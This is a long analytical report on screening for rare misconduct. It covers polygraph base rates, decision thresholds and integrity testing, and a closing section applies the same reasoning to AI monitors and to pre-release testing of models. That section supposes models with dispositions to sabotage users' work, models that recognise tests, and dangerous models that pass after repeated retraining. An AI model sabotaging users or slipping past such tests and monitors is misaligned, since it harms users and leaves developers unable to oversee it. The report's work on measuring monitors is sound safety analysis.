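Hanssen spied for about 15 years. The council judged that if he had taken three tests in that time, he would most likely have escaped detection unless the test was unrealistically accurate. The table supports this. With a 1% flag rate and an A of 0.80, a spy has an 87% chance of passing each test and a 66% chance of passing all three. With an A of 0.90, the chance of passing all three is 34%. These figures assume that the three results are independent, which makes the test look more effective, since a person who stays calm once will probably stay calm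 again.

The Webster Commission, which examined FBI security after the Hanssen case, reported that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, which the commission said had "a devastating effect on morale". The commission still wanted the FBI to expand its testing, but only among staff who could do the most harm, and it opposed punishing anyone solely because of a polygraph result.

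The council agreed with both restrictions but corrected the claim that testing fewer people minimises the risk of false positives. Testing fewer people produces fewer false positives, but each innocent person tested is just as likely to fail. If the smaller group has the same base rate of misconduct, a failed test is also just as likely to be wrong.

### Deterrence and admissions

A screen that rarely detects spies may still be useful if it discourages people from spying or persuades them to confess. The council separated these benefits from the test's validity because deterrence and confessions depend on what examinees believe about the test, just as a sticker advertising a burglar alarm can deter burglars even if the house has no alarm.

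The case for deterrence consists mainly of anecdotes and analogies. Officials told the council about John Walker, a retired naval officer who pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union. His handlers had reportedly told him to refuse any promotion that required a polygraph test, and to retire if the Navy insisted. If the story is true, the polygraph kept him out of some sensitive posts but did not stop him from spying in a post that required no test.

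The council found no direct research on whether polygraph testing deters anyone, although it thought some effect likely. Drug use in the US armed forces fell after the services introduced frequent random tests, and unpredictable speed traps work in a similar way. By the same reasoning, random polygraph tests should deter more than tests at fixed intervals. The tests may also deter honest scientists from taking or keeping a job in which a false result could damage their careers.

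There is better evidence that people make admissions during polygraph tests. Security officials in several agencies told the council that the polygraph revealed more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. Learning of a real offence this way is useful to an agency whatever the charts showed, but it is not evidence that the charts can distinguish liars from honest people. The council found no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than when attached to an inert machine they believe is a polygraph.

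Agencies that count admissions as successes can overestimate the test's accuracy. FBI officials told the council that an applicant might be rejected for confessing to a felony, for revealing something omitted from the application form, for seeming to evade the test or for a chart that indicated deception. Only the last reason clearly depends on the recorded reactions. If 50 applicants are rejected after a polygraph session, the agency cannot tell from that total alone how many the machine identified as deceptive.

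Admissions of minor lapses are also weak evidence that the interviews expose major offences, because a spy who faces prison has a much stronger reason to stay silent than someone who is anxious about having taken a document home. Unless agencies record which offence each person admitted, they cannot tell whether the interviews are exposing serious threats or mostly minor lapses.

### Treating a pass as clearance

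Officials in several agencies, including the FBI, gave the council the impression that they generally considered anyone who passed cleared of suspicion. The table of ten spies shows that passing does little to justify this. The Defense Department flags about 3% of people, which is closest to the rate at the table's intermediate cutoff, where passing lowers the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,900. The FBI flags under 1%, which is closest to the rate at the cutoff that flags the fewest people, where passing lowers the chance only to about 1 in 1,250.

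The council considered this false reassurance a danger to national security, because an agency that trusts a pass may relax its other precautions. Deterrence makes this danger harder to avoid, because it works best if employees believe the polygraph is accurate. An agency that encourages this belief may also convince the officials who decide how far to trust a pass, since they are employees who take the same test.

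Precautions that do not depend on identifying the spy avoid this conflict. A commission on the Energy Department's laboratories, headed by John Hamre, recommended management and technical changes to make espionage harder to commit and easier to notice. Such changes also limit the harm done by spies who pass the polygraph. The commission wanted to keep polygraph screening only for employees with access to the most sensitive secrets, partly because testing had severely damaged morale.

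### Attempts to defeat the test

The calculations so far assume that spies do not try to influence their results. People can consciously alter all the responses that the polygraph measures, and the council reviewed experiments in which short training made guilty volunteers substantially less likely to fail. One group of researchers produced most of these results, using mock crimes, so the size of the effect in real examinations is uncertain. Examiners say they can spot such attempts, but they did poorly in most experiments that tested this claim. Those experiments had the same limitations.

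The council found no published study that tested highly motivated people with extensive training, which a foreign intelligence service might give its agents. Attempts to influence the test are therefore likely to reduce its sensitivity most among the spies an agency most wants to catch. Suppose five of the ten spies in the table have training that cuts their chance of failing from 80% to 20%. The loosest cutoff then catches an average of five spies instead of eight and still flags 1,598 innocent people, so the false positive index rises from 200 to about 320.

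Innocent employees may also try to influence their results, because they do not want to risk their careers on an imperfect test. But in some experiments, such attempts made innocent people more likely to fail, and several agencies said they might treat a suspected attempt like a failed test.

### The polygraph profession's reply

The American Polygraph Association, the largest US association of polygraph examiners, cites 80 research projects since 1980 that found accuracy between 80% and 98%. The Congressional Research Service reports that the association concedes most of these projects concerned specific incidents rather than screening. But the association argues that screening records the same bodily responses and may rely on the same psychological principles, so it sees no reason to expect much lower accuracy. It also says that real conditions are very hard to reproduce in a laboratory,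 and it blames limited funding for the shortage of research on screening.

The next table applies three accuracy figures to the 10,000 employees, assuming that each figure holds for both spies and innocent people.

| Accuracy for both groups | Spies caught | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 1,998 | 250 |
| 90% | 9 | 999 | 111 |
| 98% | 9.8 | about 200 | 20 |

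Even with 98% accuracy, 95% of flags would be false, so nobody should lose a job over one. But an agency could find nearly all of its spies by investigating the roughly 210 people flagged, which would make the polygraph a very good first screen. The reply would weaken the council's conclusion considerably if polygraphs were that accurate in screening.

There is little reason to think it does. Under the bell-curve assumption, 98% accuracy for both groups corresponds to an A of about 0.998, far above the middle half of the council's estimates, which ran from 0.81 to 0.91. The association's lowest figure, 80%, corresponds to an A of about 0.88, close to the council's median. At that end of the range, the association and the council largely agree about the test's accuracy on specific incidents and disagree about its accuracy when examiners ask broader questions.

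The percentage of correct results can also overstate accuracy if researchers leave out the charts that examiners called inconclusive, because those are the hardest cases. The council found that the share of results without an opinion ranged from zero to 50% across nine data sets from screening studies at the Defense Department's institute. It measured accuracy with A partly because leaving out inconclusive charts affects A much less.

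Practitioners also argue that experiments underestimate accuracy because volunteers have little to lose, while a real spy fears exposure and so reacts more strongly. Two meta-analyses found better detection among more motivated examinees, which gives this argument some support. But a loyal scientist whose career depends on the result is also afraid, and fear can make an innocent person fail. The council found neither a compelling theory nor clear evidence that higher stakes improve accuracy overall, and concluded that the experiments overestimate accuracy.

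Supporters expected computer scoring to remove examiners' errors and biases. The council agreed that this was possible in principle but found no convincing evidence of it. A laboratory at Johns Hopkins University that was developing the most recent system repeatedly declined to give details of how it had built and tested its models. More recent proposals use AI to analyse speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reports that critics say such methods lack scientific support and will compound errors. If the software reacts to the same anxiety as the polygraph, a loyal but nervous employee could fail both.

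### How the Energy Department changed its programme

The Energy Department began polygraph screening in March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from its laboratories. It started with about 800 people in high-risk programmes. Congress then required a programme covering about 13,000 people and extended it the following year, although the energy secretary had said that testing 800 was enough. According to the Congressional Research Service, more than 20,000 employees could eventually have faced a test.

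Congress also told the department to take the National Research Council's findings into account. In April 2003, after their publication, the department proposed to keep the existing programme. It argued that it used the polygraph only to trigger further investigation, which the council had said was the most that a positive result could justify. This answered the objection to punishing people for failing, but did not address the problem of spies who would pass. Senator Jeff Bingaman warned of a false sense of confidence, and Senator Pete Domenici asked the department to reconsider. By September, the deputy secretary was recommending mandatory tests for about 4,500 people.

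The department went further in the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006). These require a counterintelligence evaluation, which begins with a review of personnel files, for applicants to certain high-risk positions and every five years for the people who hold them. A polygraph test is necessary only if

- the evaluation reveals possible foreign connections that warrant one;
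- the employee will work on another agency's activities and that agency requires a test;
- the employee is moving to another agency that requests one;
- the department selects the employee at random; or
- the department is investigating a specific incident.

The department estimated that it would test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007. If 3% of tests required further investigation, roughly the rate the Defense Department reported, 20,000 tests would produce about 600 cases and 2,500 tests about 75.

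The new rule also makes some flags more informative. Suppose that one in 20 employees with suspicious foreign connections is a spy, and that a flag has a likelihood ratio of 5, as at the loosest cutoff in the council's table. A flagged employee in this group then has a 21% chance of being a spy. If the department selected the employee at random from a workforce with one spy per 1,000 people, the chance after a flag is still only 0.5%.

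The department kept random tests mainly for deterrence, citing the council's view that unpredictable testing probably deters more than scheduled testing. Only one commenter on the proposed rule supported its reliance on the polygraph. The department replied that Congress had ordered it to create a polygraph programme, so it could not abandon testing altogether. It also kept its ban on punishing employees or denying them access solely because of a test result.

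The programme's basic design is still in force. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, listed the same grounds for testing in August 2026. Employees with access to classified material who refuse a test about a specific incident ordinarily lose that access.

### Leak investigations in 2026

In early September 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported that investigators had tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff to find people who had passed information to journalists. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, has about 1,500 to 2,000 members, according to *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Schneid (2026), in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, saw the tests as a sign of how far the Defense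 Department would go to stop unauthorised disclosures. In November, *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026) reported that the Justice Department was threatening its own top officials with lie detector tests.

A leak investigation has two advantages over routine screening. Examiners can ask about a particular disclosure, and investigators may be able to narrow the list of suspects first. Suppose exactly one of the 50 people tested was the leaker, and the test flags 80% of guilty people and 16% of innocent ones, as in the top row of the council's table. The test would flag about eight innocent people, and each flagged person would have roughly a 1 in 11 chance of being the leaker. Testing the whole Joint Staff for one leaker would flag between 240 and 320 innocent people, and each flagged person's chance of being the leaker would be between 1 in 300 and 1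 in 400.

Those odds make a flag in the smaller group a reasonable lead, but nowhere near proof. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (O'Neill, 2026), a former CIA officer with 27 years at the agency warns about the apparent certainty of polygraph tests. The danger is greatest if investigators chose the wrong 50 people, because the test would still flag about eight of them on average, all of them innocent.

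## Setting the cutoff and deciding what follows a flag

Interviewing an innocent member of the Joint Staff does much less harm than dismissing one, so an interview requires less evidence. A simple rule gives the probability of guilt required for each response, based on such harms.

### The probability needed before acting

Let p be the probability that a flagged person is an offender. Acting against an offender brings a net benefit B, and acting against an innocent person does harm C. On average, acting gains

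p × B − (1 − p) × C.

This is positive when p/(1 − p) is greater than C/B, which is the same condition as

p > C/(C + B).

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this threshold in the 1970s for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that B is how much better a sick patient does with treatment than without it, and C is how much worse a healthy patient does. If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50%, which is Meehl and Rosen's condition. If the benefit of acting against an offender is 99 times the harm of acting against an innocent person, the threshold is 1%.

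The rule also sets the cutoff. An appendix to the National Research Council's polygraph review applies the rule to each score separately to minimise the total harm from errors. The cutoff is the score whose frequency among offenders, divided by its frequency among innocent people, equals the odds of innocence before the test multiplied by C/B. The cutoff should be stricter when misconduct is rarer or false flags do more harm.

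The next table applies this to the council's hypothetical laboratory, which has ten spies among 10,000 employees. It shows the net benefit of acting on every flag, measured in multiples of the harm done to one innocent person.

| B divided by C | Catch 8 spies, flag 1,598 innocent | Catch 5, flag 340 | Catch 2, flag 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1,198 | −90 | 61 |
| 200 | 2 | 660 | 361 |
| 1,000 | 6,402 | 4,660 | 1,961 |

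In the middle row, acting against a spy is worth 200 times the harm of a false flag. The loosest cutoff produces just under 200 false flags per spy, so its benefit barely exceeds its harm. The intermediate cutoff is much better, because loosening it further catches only three more spies and adds 419 false flags for each. An agency can miss this if it checks only the average across everyone it flags. The people just above the cutoff are the weakest suspects, and flagging them also has to produce fewer than 200 false flags per spy.

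### Dismissing 200 people to remove one spy

Suppose each spy will do $1 billion of damage unless dismissed, and wrongly dismissing a loyal employee does $2 million of harm, counting the lost career and the cost of a replacement. The threshold for dismissal is then 2/(2 + 1,000), or about 0.2%. At the loosest cutoff, a flagged employee has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, so the rule implies dismissing all 1,606 people the test flags. Dismissing the eight spies would prevent $8 billion of damage, and dismissing the 1,598 innocent people would do $3.2 billion of harm.

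A screen whose flags are wrong 99.5% of the time can justify even dismissal if the harm is large enough and the inputs are right. But if each spy would do $10 billion of damage, the threshold for dismissal falls to about 1 in 5,000. Even an employee who passes the screen has a 1 in 4,200 chance of being a spy, which is above that threshold. An employer following the rule would therefore dismiss the entire staff without testing anyone, and a result like that means the inputs need checking.

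The damage from an undetected spy is the least certain of these figures. The National Research Council called it the hardest to estimate, because it ranges from almost nothing to enormous sums. The council cited a study of the 139 Americans officially charged with spying between 1940 and 1994, many of them junior staff who needed money and naively tried to sell a few secrets. Of the spies caught since 1978, 38% were on their first attempt. The rule depends on the average damage from spies the test would catch, which may be far below the worst case. If one spy in 20 would do $1 billion of damage and the rest almost none, the average is $50 million and the threshold for dismissal rises to 3.8%.

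### Whether acting prevents the harm

The calculation also assumes that dismissing a spy prevents all the damage. A spy may already have handed over the most valuable documents, or the foreign service may recruit a replacement. In the $1 billion example, dismissing everyone flagged is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 40% of the damage. If it prevents 10%, the threshold for dismissal rises from 0.2% to 2%, four times the probability that a flagged person is a spy.

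Doctors face the same problem with treatments that sometimes fail. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends the threshold to cover such treatments. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version, if a treatment prevents half as much illness, the probability of disease must be twice as high to justify giving it.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. If a test looks for disloyal employees, and one in 50 of them would ever commit sabotage, the benefit of removing a disloyal employee is a fiftieth of the damage from sabotage. If the test instead predicts sabotage, p already accounts for the 1-in-50 chance, and also dividing the benefit by 50 would make the threshold about 50 times too high.

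The timing of a flag also matters. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) consider software that detects AI-generated impersonation in video calls. Even a perfect detector doesn't prevent fraud if its warning arrives after the victim has sent the money, or if the victim ignores it. They therefore propose measuring the share of attacks stopped before the victim complies. They would also report the share of legitimate calls that proceed undisturbed, because a system that interrupts every call would stop most attacks too.

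### Whether something cheaper would work

B compares acting with doing nothing, but an agency usually has other options. Suppose the laboratory requires two people to be present whenever anyone opens a sensitive file. If the rule costs $20,000 per employee and prevents 80% of the damage, it saves $8 billion for $200 million. Dismissing everyone flagged saves the same amount, but it does 16 times as much harm, and innocent people lose their jobs.

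The two-person rule also weakens the case for dismissal. Each spy can now do only $200 million of damage, so the probability of being a spy that justifies dismissal rises to about 1%. A flagged person has a 0.5% probability of being a spy, which no longer meets that threshold.

One of the attacks that Ho and colleagues describe failed for a similar reason. Someone impersonated a Ferrari executive, and the person they contacted stopped the attack by asking a question that the real executive could answer. Nobody had to determine whether the voice was synthetic.

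An appendix to the polygraph review provides a table for making such comparisons. It lists five policies, from no screening to intensive screening without a polygraph. For each policy, an analyst would enter the financial cost and the numbers of remaining spies, false accusations and security violations. The National Research Council left the entries blank because it had not been asked for a policy analysis and thought many of the figures would be hard to estimate.

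### Whether harms to innocent people can be added up

The rule subtracts the harm to 1,598 innocent people from the benefit of removing eight spies. This assumes that other people's safety can make up for a ruined career, although the dismissed employees get nothing in return.

The National Research Council advised against using a calculation of this kind to decide polygraph policy. It saw no scientific basis for putting some of the benefits and drawbacks on a single scale, and expected well-informed people to disagree about, for example, how much staff morale matters compared with a slightly better chance of catching a saboteur. It wanted elected officials or their representatives to make the choice. One of its appendices presents the opposing argument that, without an explicit analysis, specialists may keep an outdated policy out of habit or place too much faith in their own methods.

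OTA raised a different objection, that American society generally punishes bad deeds rather than bad dispositions and assumes that people can control themselves. A person who loses a job because a test predicted theft is denied the chance to behave well. No estimate of C can fully answer this objection, which is about the reason for the harm as well as its size.

An agency can give more weight to harm done to innocent people, as Djulbegovic and colleagues allow patients to do with the side effects of treatment. If it counts a wrongful dismissal as ten times worse than the $2 million suggests, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.2% to 2%. The agency can instead refuse to punish anyone below a fixed probability of guilt, whatever the benefit. Courts seem to do something like this. The 75% that federal judges associated with clear and convincing evidence would follow from the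 cost rule only if wrongly detaining someone were three times as bad as releasing a dangerous defendant. The standard makes more sense as a protection that defendants keep even when detaining them would be useful.

The objection is much weaker against a records check that the employee barely notices. Organisations justify locked doors and bag searches by adding up small burdens. The rule is therefore reasonable for deciding whom to investigate, but not a good way to decide whom to punish.

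### The dispute over false positives in hiring

Psychologists argued about these questions in the early 1990s, when employers were adopting integrity tests. One argument against the tests runs as follows:

1. Few applicants would steal, so most of those who fail the test are honest.
2. An employer should not use a test if a person who fails it is more likely to be suitable than unsuitable.
3. Employers should therefore not use integrity tests.

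Martin and Terris named this the false-positive argument in 1991 and attributed it to several other psychologists. They thought it had merit in some situations but was generally wrong in hiring.

Dalton and Metzger (1993) argued in *"Integrity testing" for personnel selection* that, even on the most charitable assumptions, the tests label too many honest applicants as potential thieves. They concluded that the tests were largely without merit for selecting staff. The available data support their premise, since 97% of the people who failed in the largest theft study were never caught stealing. But whether the tests flag too many honest applicants depends on how harmful it is to reject one compared with hiring a thief, and a count of false positives doesn't measure that.

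In *Misconceptions in Martin and Terris's (1991) "Predicting Infrequent Behavior"*, Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel objected that none of the articles Martin and Terris cited had truly made the false-positive argument. They also used a threshold model to show that the argument's soundness depends on what is gained or lost from each outcome. Lieblich, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues had already applied this kind of reasoning to lie detection in *Decision theory approach to the problem of polygraph interrogation*, which described typical misuses of polygraph results and worked through an example based on experiments with 399 people.

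In *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"*, Martin and Terris (1994) rejected every criticism and accused their critics of repeating the error they had identified.

The cost rule resolves most of the dispute. The second premise sets the threshold at 50%, which is correct only if B equals C, so Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel were right that the decision depends on costs. But when the number of posts is fixed, the cost rule supports Martin and Terris's conclusion. As Ones and colleagues argued, the employer then has to reject someone, and that person will usually be honest with or without the test. C, the extra harm from a wrong flag, is therefore close to zero, and a flag can be useful even if it is wrong 97% of the time.

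An employer that selects for integrity is less able to select for other qualities. Sackett gives the example of a supermarket with two applicants for each cashier's job, which must decide whether to select for speed and accuracy, customer service or good conduct. If it selects mostly for integrity, it may hire slower cashiers.

An agency does not have to dismiss a fixed number of its existing staff, so the whole harm of a wrong dismissal counts. That harm is also larger than the harm of wrongly rejecting an applicant. The National Research Council pointed out that a dismissed employee loses the value of skills that are useful only in that job, while the agency must train a replacement and may lose a valuable contributor. Among applicants, the council thought that wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist probably does more harm than wrongly rejecting a baggage screener.

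An integrity test can also become an accusation if other employers learn the result. OTA observed that people who do badly in arithmetic can look for work that requires none, but people who fail an integrity test have no equivalent option, because no job requires dishonesty. Rejected applicants might even decide they have nothing to lose by stealing, since they have already been punished for it, although OTA knew of no research on whether this happens.

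### Testing flagged people again

If a further test is available, an agency can use it on a flagged person instead of either dismissing them or doing nothing. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the same choice in medicine, both set on the probability that the patient has the disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without further testing above the upper one. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

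Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, works through the algebra. If the further test costs T and has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the thresholds are

- lower: (f × C + T) / (s × B + f × C)
- upper: ((1 − f) × C − T) / ((1 − s) × B + (1 − f) × C).

Suppose the laboratory can investigate a flagged employee for $250,000, and that the investigation implicates 90% of spies and 1% of innocent people. With the original figures of $1 billion and $2 million, the lower threshold is 0.03% and the upper one is 1.7%. A flagged employee has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, which is between the two thresholds, so the laboratory should investigate. The simpler rule set the threshold for dismissal at 0.2% only because it left out the option of investigating. An employee who passes the screen has a 0.024% chance of being a spy, just below the lower threshold.

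The council's appendix multiplies the two stages' sensitivities, and likewise their false-positive rates, which is valid if the investigation's errors are independent of the polygraph's. Together the two stages then catch 72% of spies (80% × 90%) and implicate 0.16% of innocent people (16% × 1%). Investigating everyone flagged, instead of dismissing them all, spares about 1,580 innocent people and lets slightly less than one additional spy escape, on average.

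An employee with relatives abroad, however, may be anxious during the polygraph and also look suspicious to an investigator. In the worst case, the polygraph flags every innocent person whom an investigation would wrongly implicate.

| Relationship between innocent people's errors | Spies implicated by both | Innocent people implicated by both | Chance that a person implicated by both is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
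| Independent | 7.2 | 16 | 31% |
| Fully shared | 7.2 | 100 | 6.7% |

The investigation is equally accurate in both rows when judged on the whole staff, so an agency that measured its accuracy on ordinary employees would see no difference between them. But with shared errors, it wrongly implicates 6.3% of the innocent people who reach it, instead of 1%.

Shared misses have the opposite effect. If the one spy in ten whom an investigation would miss also passes the polygraph, the two stages together catch eight spies instead of 7.2, because the investigation misses none of the spies the polygraph flagged.

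Agencies can cause a test and its follow-up to share errors. At least one agency follows a positive polygraph test with a somewhat different polygraph test. The National Research Council warned that examiners who see a colleague's verdict before giving their own will agree more often but probably be less accurate. The second investigator should therefore judge the evidence without knowing the polygraph result, although this is difficult if only flagged people are investigated. The 90% and 1% in this example are also optimistic, because there is no follow-up test more accurate than the polygraph.

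Job applicants are harmed most when employers' tests make the same errors. Suppose an honest person has a 40% chance of failing an integrity test. If the errors were independent, that person would have about a 1% chance of failing at all five employers they applied to. If all five use the same test and the applicant answers it the same way each time, the chance is 40%.

### Choosing whom to test and combining signs

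An agency can also reduce the number of false flags per spy caught by testing only employees who are more likely to be spies. Suppose that 1,000 of the laboratory's employees have unexplained foreign contacts, and that five of the ten spies are among them. Testing only this group at the loosest cutoff catches four spies and flags about 159 innocent people. That is about 40 false flags per spy caught instead of 200, but the other five spies are never tested.

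Selecting people by the sensitivity of their work may leave the base rate unchanged, but a spy in a sensitive post can do more damage. B is therefore larger, so a lower probability is enough to justify investigation.

The order of the tests affects the cost. Investigating all 10,000 employees at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 billion, while investigating only those the polygraph flags would cost about $400 million. The council found no study of whether the polygraph works better early or late in such a sequence.

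An agency can flag anyone who tests positive on either test, instead of requiring positives on both. If the tests' errors are independent, this rule would catch 9.8 of the ten spies on average but flag about 1,680 innocent people. The National Research Council noted that doctors often use such combinations to rule a disease out, because a patient who is negative on every test is very unlikely to have it. An agency that adopts this rule may need a stricter cutoff on each test to keep the false positives manageable. Ben-Yashar, Nitzan and Vos (2006), in *Comparison of Optimal Cutoff Points for Single and Multiple Tests in Personnel Selection*, likewise set the cutoffs and the combination rule jointly.

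Statistical models can weigh many signs at once and are usually better than either simple rule, but fitting them requires data on many known offenders. Ten yes-or-no signs can occur in 1,024 combinations, so 139 known spies would leave most combinations with no cases. Medical studies of this kind typically use at least several hundred patients in each diagnostic group.

In practice, agencies seem to have relied on judgement. The council found no written standard at any agency for combining polygraph results with other information. When it asked for the Energy Department's manual on the subject, officials first said the manual was restricted and later said they were still preparing it.

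### Matching the response to the evidence

The next table sets an illustrative standard for each of four responses in a workforce with one spy per 1,000 employees. The third column gives the number of innocent people affected for each spy if everyone who receives the response only just meets the standard. The last column gives the likelihood ratio the evidence needs to meet it.

| Response | Lowest probability of guilt | Innocent people affected per spy | Likelihood ratio needed |
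|---|---|---|---|
| Check existing records | 0.1% | 999 | 1 |
| Full investigation | 0.4% | 249 | 4 |
| Temporary loss of access | 5% | 19 | 53 |
| Dismissal | 90% | 0.1 | about 9,000 |

The agency can check every employee's records without a flag. A polygraph flag has a likelihood ratio of 5 at the loosest cutoff, which is enough to justify an investigation but nothing more. If the investigation also implicates the employee, the combined ratio is 450 if the errors are independent and 72 if they are fully shared. Either ratio would justify suspending access but is far too low to justify dismissal, which requires a different kind of evidence, such as a traced payment or a confession that investigators have confirmed.

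An urgent threat can justify acting before investigating. If an employee is about to copy a weapons design, or a caller wants money within the hour, an investigation will finish too late to prevent the harm. Briefly delaying the copying or the payment does little harm if the person is innocent, so it can be justified on weaker evidence than a long suspension.

Losing access is an inconvenience if it lasts a week but can end a career if it lasts years, as it did for the CIA officers with unresolved polygraph cases. Evidence that justifies a short restriction may not justify a long one, so a temporary restriction needs a date on which access returns unless investigators have found more evidence.

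## Deciding whether to screen an AI model or its actions

A company that develops AI can screen a model, its actions, or both. It can test the model before release and hold it back if it fails, much as an agency vets an applicant. It can also run a monitor, a separate program that checks the model's actions during use and blocks or reports suspicious ones. The base rate is the share of models that would commit catastrophic misconduct when the company screens models, and the share of actions that are part of such misconduct when it screens actions.

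### A frequency for actions and a probability for the model

For actions, the base rate is a frequency. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one task in a million, and its users give it a billion tasks, it will make about 1,000 such mistakes. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks. The next table compares this monitor with the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph test at its loosest cutoff.

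| | AI monitor | Polygraph |
|---|---|---|
| Number screened | 1 billion tasks | 10,000 employees |
| Base rate | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 16% |
| Correct flags | 900 | 8 |
| False flags | about 1 million | 1,598 |
| False positive index | about 1,100 | 200 |

The monitor's false-positive rate is 160 times lower than the polygraph's, but it still produces more than five times as many false flags for each correct one, because the base rate is 1,000 times lower. For at least half its flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one in 1.1 million harmless tasks.

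A billion tasks is a realistic number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. If a person needed one minute to dismiss each false alarm, a million would take nearly 17,000 hours. To clear them in one day, a developer would need more than 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

The base rate for a model is the probability, before any test, that it has a dangerous disposition, such as a tendency to sabotage its users' work. Developers have few past models from which to estimate it. If one of 20 earlier models had such a disposition, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 0.1% to 25%. Even that range is too narrow. Developers often train successive models in similar ways, so the 20 models may not be independent, and the new model may differ from them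 because it can do things that no earlier one could.

The next table shows what a result would mean across this range if the test flagged 90% of offenders and 10% of innocent examinees, as the invented test in the first section does.

| Probability before the test | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 75% | 3.6% |

A flagged model is almost certainly harmless in the top row and probably dangerous in the bottom row. A developer that tests ten harmless models a year would wrongly flag only one on average, whereas the invented agency wrongly flagged 990 employees. Someone who screens models therefore has to interpret a few results with a very uncertain base rate, while someone who monitors actions can have a well-measured base rate but too many alarms to read.

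### One wrong pass, repeated in every copy

A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once. They all have the same weights, the numbers learned in training, so they also share the same faults. By contrast, an agency that wrongly clears one spy has not cleared the others, because employees differ from one another.

| | 10,000 employees | 10,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each is an offender | 0.1% | 0.1% |
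| Average number of offenders | 10 | 10 |
| Actual number of offenders | close to 10 | 0, or (1 chance in 1,000) all 10,000 |
| Offenders who pass a test that catches 80% | about 2 | 0, or (1 chance in 5,000) all 10,000 |

The averages are the same, but the agency can expect a couple of spies on its staff and plan for them. The developer will probably have no dangerous copies, but if it is unlucky, every copy will be dangerous. Testing each copy separately would not help, since it amounts to testing one copy 10,000 times.

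The copies won't necessarily all misbehave at the same time, because they receive different instructions and work with different tools. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which even minor changes to the wording of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20%. But if a situation triggers the fault in one copy, it is likely to do so in any other copy that faces it.

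Using several developers' models may spread the risk less than hoped. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether a worried manager should admit to being afraid. Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, one model's repeated answers agreed more than 90% of the time on average. Answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time. These dilemmas did not involve catastrophic acts, so the result is only a reason to check whether different models also share dangerous faults.

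Models are also easier to examine than people. A developer can reset a model after each test, so that it remembers nothing, and run the same scenario a thousand times. This measures how often the model misbehaves in that scenario, although it cannot make up for a scenario that never provokes the misconduct, or for a model that recognises the test. (Later sections discuss test recognition and what a clean record proves.)

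Developers can also examine a model's internal signals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes activation probing, in which a small classifier uses these signals instead of the model's text. The polygraph was also supposed to provide evidence independent of what the examinee said, so researchers need to measure a probe's sensitivity and false-positive rate before anyone relies on it.

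If a model fails a test, the developer can retrain it and test it again. This is a great advantage if retraining removes the fault, but otherwise each new version has another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models, retraining never removes the danger, and each version's result is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of seven versions passes is then 52%. A developer should therefore report how many versions failed before one passed, and keep some tests that it never uses to guide retraining.

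### Asking a model about itself

The easiest test to give is a questionnaire. Language models answer questionnaires readily, and researchers have given them many of the personality inventories that psychologists use on people. Such a test is useful to an employer only if the answers predict conduct, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 checked whether they do for models.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models standard questionnaires on personality and self-control, then tested them on tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (a tendency to give in to other people's opinions). Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly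 raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on its sycophancy. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, 2026) likewise found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match models' behaviour in tasks, and some were negatively correlated with it.

The questionnaires may have been at fault, since psychologists wrote them for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were highly consistent and could be grouped into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 samples of the models' ordinary responses and had 151 people rate a subset for the same traits.

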